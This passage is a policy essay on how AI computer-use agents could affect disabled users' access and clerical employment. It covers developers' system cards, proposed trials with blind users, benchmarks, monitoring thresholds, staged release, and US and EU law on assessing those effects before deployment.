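
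Cheaper models fail more often, so a blind user who can afford only a weak agent would have more errors to find and would take longer to find each one.

Having a job does not guarantee access to a good agent either. Only 42 per cent of the workers Shock and Silverman surveyed said that their employer provided AI tools, and some of those wanted ChatGPT but were allowed only Copilot. People without a job have no employer with a duty to pay for an agent. Companies that want to automate clerical work could therefore get the best agents before the disabled people who were supposed to benefit from them. For some of these people, guidance from a tool such as AskEase would be a much cheaper alternative.

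### Do gains in access offset lost jobs?

The total benefit to users could exceed the total loss to clerks. Suppose agents save 100,000 disabled people an hour a week each, and each hour is worth $10 to them. The gain is $52 million a year, about the annual pay of 1,000 bookkeeping clerks. If fewer than 1,000 clerks lost their jobs, the gain would exceed their lost pay.

But no one person receives the sum of these gains and losses. A blind bookkeeper who loses a job at the median pay of $50,670 gains easier access worth $520 a year, and a sighted one may gain nothing. The money saved on wages goes to the employer, the agent's developer and perhaps the employer's customers. None of them owes the bookkeeper a share, and the users who gained from easier access may never have dealt with the employer. Compensation may therefore go unpaid even if the total shows that it would be affordable.

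The same person can also both gain and lose, without the gain making up for the loss. Steve Way, a disabled actor and writer, types by clicking on an on-screen keyboard one letter at a time, or dictates when he is tired. In *The Accommodation Was Always Possible* (Way, 2026), he describes himself as someone who needs AI to work. He also belongs to the two unions that went on strike in 2023, partly to stop AI from replacing actors and writers. He lost jobs and health care because of the strikes, and better dictation software did not replace that income.

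Any transfer would have to come from outside the market, for example through severance rules, unemployment benefits or taxes. In research reviewed by Manning and Aguirre, severance worth two months' pay let people search for longer but did not noticeably raise their later wages. Nine extra weeks of unemployment benefit raised wages in new jobs by 0.5 per cent in Austria, while a German study found that longer benefits lowered them. Lump sums helped people return to permanent jobs, especially those with little savings. A few months' money can thus make a displaced secretary's job search easier, but if the next job pays less, the loss continues long after the payments end.

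## How could these effects be assessed before deployment?

An assessment before release could show how well disabled people can use an agent and how many hours of clerical work it saves. It could show much less about job losses, because those depend on what employers and their customers do later. So far, developers have mainly tested agents for misuse, mistakes and catastrophic risk.

### What developers tested

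AI developers describe a model and the tests they ran before its release in a document called a system card or model card. For the computer-use feature released in October 2024, this was Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*. Anthropic's testers looked for ways to abuse the feature and found that people could use it to create accounts in bulk, spread content, get around age checks and fill in forms abusively. The company also checked whether the feature would help anyone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It did not report a test with disabled users or an estimate of effects on employment, although one of its two demonstrations was clerical work. In that demonstration, Claude took a spreadsheet of suppliers, looked up missing details in a search portal and filled in a form for each company.

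In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic wrote that computer use mattered because "a vast amount of modern work happens via computers." It argued that the feature mainly lets AI apply skills it already has, so the chief concerns were present-day harms. It discussed deliberate misuse, election interference and prompt injection, in which text on a page tricks the agent. The same reasoning applies to job displacement, since a model that already understands invoices can replace a clerk only once it can operate the accounting program.

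When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it wrote in the *Operator System Card* (2025) that the agent could "broaden access to technology", but it reported no test of this. It did test for mistakes. In 100 typical requests, an early version made 13 errors, five of which were irreversible or potentially severe, such as emailing the wrong person or setting a reminder to take medicine for the wrong date. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before important actions, and estimated that this cut the risk by about 90 per cent. In a separate test, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have.

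A confirmation helps only if the user notices the mistake. If an agent makes *e* serious errors per 100 tasks, asks for confirmation in a share *r* of them, and the user then catches a share *q*, the number left is

*e*(1 − *rq*).

With *e* = 5 and *r* = 0.92, a user who catches every mistake is left with 0.4 serious errors per 100 tasks, while one who catches half is left with 2.7. Blind users may have been closer to 2.7, because a screen reader could not read Operator's display. A trial with blind users could have measured *q* before release.

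Current system cards are much longer but cover similar topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to over 200 pages and reports tests in seven areas: catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agent safety, alignment, model welfare, and capabilities. Scores on office-work benchmarks appear under capabilities. The launch page for the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on safety and alignment but none on employment or accessibility. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions tests in workplace settings, but these concern unauthorised transactions and lost data rather than effects on workers.

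The same documents show that developers could do more. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra separately for users under 18, in six categories, and could run similar tests for blind users. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with people in one occupation, its own researchers and engineers. Anthropic judged the model to be well below their level, measured how much it sped up their work, and had the research organisation METR run outside tests. Anthropic does this because AI that automates AI research could be dangerous, but the same kind of comparison would work for bookkeeping clerks.

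Both companies also study employment outside their system cards, Anthropic through its economic index and OpenAI through a benchmark of professional work. Neither appears to have made a release depend on the results.

### Trials with disabled users

A trial before release can show whether disabled people complete more tasks with an agent than with their usual tools, and whether they notice its mistakes. Before it built Operator, OpenAI worked with blind testers on Be My AI, an app that describes images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried an early version for several months in 2023. The app still made errors, and its maker warned people not to rely on it for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street. Agent developers could likewise use trials to decide which tasks to fix and which to warn about.

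A small trial can detect large differences, as the AskEase study did with 12 people. Rare serious errors are harder to rule out. If *n* independent attempts produce no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For example, if 12 people made 25 requests each and none of the 300 attempts produced a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100.

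A trial also covers only the version tested, and an update can change how an agent reports its work. Developers could reduce the risk of missing such a change by having the same testers repeat a short set of tasks before each major update.

### Tests on tasks from real occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) is a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

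Such a benchmark can show which occupations' work AI is starting to do well. *GDPval* includes customer service representatives, medical secretaries and order clerks, though not bookkeeping clerks. But a model that matches experts on half of the tasks may not be able to do half of the job, because each request came with the necessary files and instructions, whereas a clerk often has to find out what the task is. The models also produced documents and spreadsheets without having to operate an employer's software. To estimate the share of working hours an agent could take over, researchers would have to sample tasks in proportion to the time clerks spend on them, and include phone calls and interruptions.

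Tests at release can also understate what an agent will do a few months later. When Anthropic let Claude 3.5 Sonnet take 50 steps instead of 15, its success rate on OSWorld's office tasks rose from 7.7 to 17.9 per cent. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, Koh and colleagues had a stronger model divide long web tasks among several copies of a smaller one, which raised the smaller model's success rate from 8.5 to 34.0 per cent without changing the model itself. An employment assessment should therefore test agents with the best available supporting software and generous step limits, and researchers should repeat it as the software improves.

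### An early warning of cheap automation

*Agent in a Bottle* proposes a more specific warning sign, which is an agent's ability to build a cheap program for a large repetitive job. The agent receives millions of similar cases without the answers, and has ten hours and a limited number of tokens. It can write rules, train a small model or combine the two. If the program costs *B* to build and *c* to run on each of *N* cases, the average cost per case is

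*B*/*N* + *c*.

In one task, the program had to find a product's attribute, such as its material, in a shop listing, or report that the listing did not give it. This resembles finding the due date on an invoice. Having Claude Opus 5 answer all 4.77 million cases one at a time would have cost about $27,900. The programs that Opus 5 built cost $31.40 on average and kept over 95 per cent of its score. However, of 60 runs by ten models on three tasks, 48 scored clearly below the same model answering directly, and eight used up their budget without delivering a result.

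This warning could come too late for a large company. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and needs ten seconds per case costs about 8.3 cents per case, while Opus 5 answering directly costs about 0.6 cents. If the model's answers are good enough, the company already has a reason to replace the clerk, and a program that costs almost nothing per case would save little more.

The measure could be more informative about small firms. The $5,000 script in the earlier example paid for itself only after about 3,300 invoices. If an agent could build an equally good script for $31.40, it would pay for itself after 21. The benchmark does not yet show that agents can do this, because its tasks are reading shop listings, judging search results and detecting AI-written text. It also has no human scores to compare with the agents'. Adding invoices and other office records, and clerks' results on them, would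 make the benchmark a better warning of effects on clerical work.

### Pilots with employers

In a pilot, some workers or firms get the agent and others carry on as before, so researchers can measure what changes in a real office. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) used a similar comparison, following about 5,000 customer support staff as a company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more issues per hour, and the least experienced gained most. The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, but the researchers could compare staff who had it with those still waiting.

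A pilot can measure hours, errors and time spent checking, none of which a benchmark measures well. It can also include disabled staff and record whether the agent works with their assistive technology. But employers who volunteer may be unusually enthusiastic, and may promise not to dismiss anyone during the trial. A pilot also misses effects outside the firm. A 1985 test of cash machines in a few bank branches, for example, would not have shown that banks would open more branches and later close many of them.

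### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can detect these later changes. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a developer or government to explain away a bad result. Economists already use such a threshold for recessions. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it as a trigger for automatic payments to households, so that help would not have to wait for a political debate. The rule can give false alarms, as in 2024, when it signalled a recession that did not follow.

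AI developers also use thresholds, but for dangerous capabilities. The framework that OpenAI applied to Operator allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower in areas such as cybersecurity. No developer appears to have set a similar threshold for effects on employment.

A threshold for clerical jobs would be hard to choose, because the US payroll data can reliably detect a gap between exposed and other occupations only when the gap reaches about 8 to 10 points. A lower threshold would produce many false alarms, and a higher one would be crossed only after many people had lost work. Hiring of young people has changed more than total employment so far, so it might give an earlier signal.

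### An example: an invoice agent

The table sketches how a developer that wants to sell an agent for entering supplier invoices could combine these methods to assess it. The numbers are illustrative, but the developer would have to set its own and publish them before seeing any results.

| Question | Population and measure | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the entries correct? | 3,000 past invoices, including credit notes and poor scans; unreported errors in the supplier, amount or due date | Clerks' entries for the same invoices | If the agent makes more errors than the clerks, sell it only for use with a check of every invoice |
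| Can disabled clerks use and check it? | 24 clerks: 8 blind, 8 with low vision, 8 with motor impairments; correct invoices per hour and planted errors caught | The same clerks with their usual tools; non-disabled clerks using the agent | If disabled clerks are slower than with their usual tools, or catch fewer errors than their colleagues, redesign the agent before release |
| How much work does it save? | 60 firms with 300 invoice clerks, over six months; paid hours per 100 invoices, including checking | Half the firms, chosen at random, wait six months for the agent | If hours fall by more than 30 per cent, give full access only to employers that have warned staff and planned retraining |
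| What happens to jobs? | Clerical posts and new hires at customers, every quarter for two years | Similar firms without the agent | If posts fall 10 per cent further than at the other firms, accept no new customers until an outside review |

If the agent passes all four tests, the developer expands sales. The first two tests could take weeks and the third takes half a year. The fourth can begin only after release, so the developer would have to remain able to slow sales.

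The six-month pilot would have too few clerks to replace the last test. Suppose one post in ten at these firms would disappear or fall vacant even without the agent. With 150 clerks in each group, the pilot would reliably detect an effect only if the agent raised that share by about 10 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 1,600 clerks in each group, and more if clerks at the same firm tend to lose their jobs together.

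The results could also conflict. The agent might let blind clerks enter twice as many invoices while halving the hours of work for everyone. Measurement can't settle how much weight each result deserves, but the developer could separate the two uses. It could first sell the agent to individuals, with a daily limit on invoices, and allow bulk processing later. OpenAI released Operator in a similar order, although for other reasons. It gave individuals access first, and about seven weeks later it let developers build the underlying model into their own products, including for "internal process automation".

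### Can anyone know early enough?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to assessing any technology before deployment. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For agents, the main unknown is how employers and their customers will respond, which nobody can observe before agents are in wide use.

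The dilemma is weaker for access than for jobs. A blind user can discover within an hour that an agent's report is unreadable, and a developer can fix this before release. Measuring the hours saved per invoice takes months, and measuring changes in employment can take years. Uncertainty about jobs is therefore no reason to skip the tests with disabled users.

Collingridge's answer was to keep technologies flexible, so that people could correct mistakes when they found them. Staged release follows this idea. Anthropic made a related argument in 2024, saying it was better to introduce computer use while models were still weak enough to pose little catastrophic risk. Early release makes sense for security, because attackers will test even a weak agent, but it reveals little about employment, because no employer would replace clerks with an agent that completes 14.9 per cent of its tasks. The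 effects on employment may not appear until agents are reliable enough, and may then appear suddenly.

Releasing a capable agent to a limited number of employers first would be more informative, but each stage would have to last long enough to show whether they hire fewer clerks. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to all paying users within days, which may be enough time to find a technical fault but not to observe a change in hiring.

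Developers can also restrict an agent that runs on their own computers, which makes it easier to control than a machine already installed in an office. But an employer that has dismissed its clerks has lost their knowledge of its suppliers. And if an agent has written a program that runs without the agent, as nearly all of those in *Agent in a Bottle* do, the employer can keep using it even if the developer withdraws the agent.

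### Would one developer's delay matter?

A developer can object that holding back its agent only sends customers to a rival. If the developer supplies 40 per cent of the market and 90 per cent of its customers would switch, its delay prevents only 4 per cent of total use, while the developer bears the whole cost. Several companies now sell agents with similar scores, so a high rate of switching is plausible.

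This is a strong objection to one developer delaying release alone, but a weaker one to assessment. Published results from one developer's pilot with an employer would also be evidence about rival agents that do the same work. Developers could share the cost of such pilots, and governments could require all of them to run the same tests. Redesigning an agent for blind users may also attract customers, especially public bodies and employers with duties to disabled staff.

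Duties on employers would also avoid much of the problem, because they apply whichever agent a company buys. Employers decide whether to retrain a clerk, leave a post empty or dismiss someone, and they have records of the outcome. A developer can see how many invoices its agent processes, but usually not who used to process them. A sensible division would make developers responsible for testing access and reliability, and employers for reporting changes in hours and jobs.

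### What the law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. This duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and what they will do if it does.

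The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk at work when it helps to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor people. An agent that only enters invoices would generally fall outside this definition, even if the employer then dismissed the clerks who used to do it. The duties for high-risk systems have also been postponed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

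Developers of the most capable models have separate duties. Anthropic's compliance framework covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The California law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. A gradual loss of clerical jobs would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many were lost.

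The federal WARN Act requires US companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, whatever the cause. Either one generally means the loss of at least 50 jobs at one site, so a company that cuts seven of its ten bookkeeping clerks would not have to give notice. Since March 2025, New York State's own layoff notice form has asked whether automation, including AI, contributed to the layoffs. Employers answer for themselves, and early press reports found that no company had ticked the box.

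A bill introduced in the US Senate in November 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would go further. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled because of it. The number of unfilled posts could be the most useful figure, because the fall in young people's employment has come mainly from reduced hiring. But employers would have to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, and the reports would come only after the jobs had been lost.

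The bill's prospects are uncertain. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States but could advance when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The White House may still oppose it. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again in the new Congress.

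Anthropic's chief executive has proposed mandatory risk assessments for the most advanced developers, with outside testing and a government power to block risky training. It is unclear whether these assessments would cover employment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) introduces the subject with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, which suggests that they are the main targets. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published two months earlier, also listed "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI. A law based on this longer list could require developers to assess effects on jobs, but only if it included this requirement explicitly and specified what they had to measure.

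Amodei has also supported collecting data on AI's effects on work. In June, Amodei (2026) described this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as one of several steps that safety advocates had favoured while AI's larger effects were still uncertain, and called such steps "not enough". Even this step is incomplete for clerical work, since no US law yet requires employers to report how many hours or jobs an agent has replaced.
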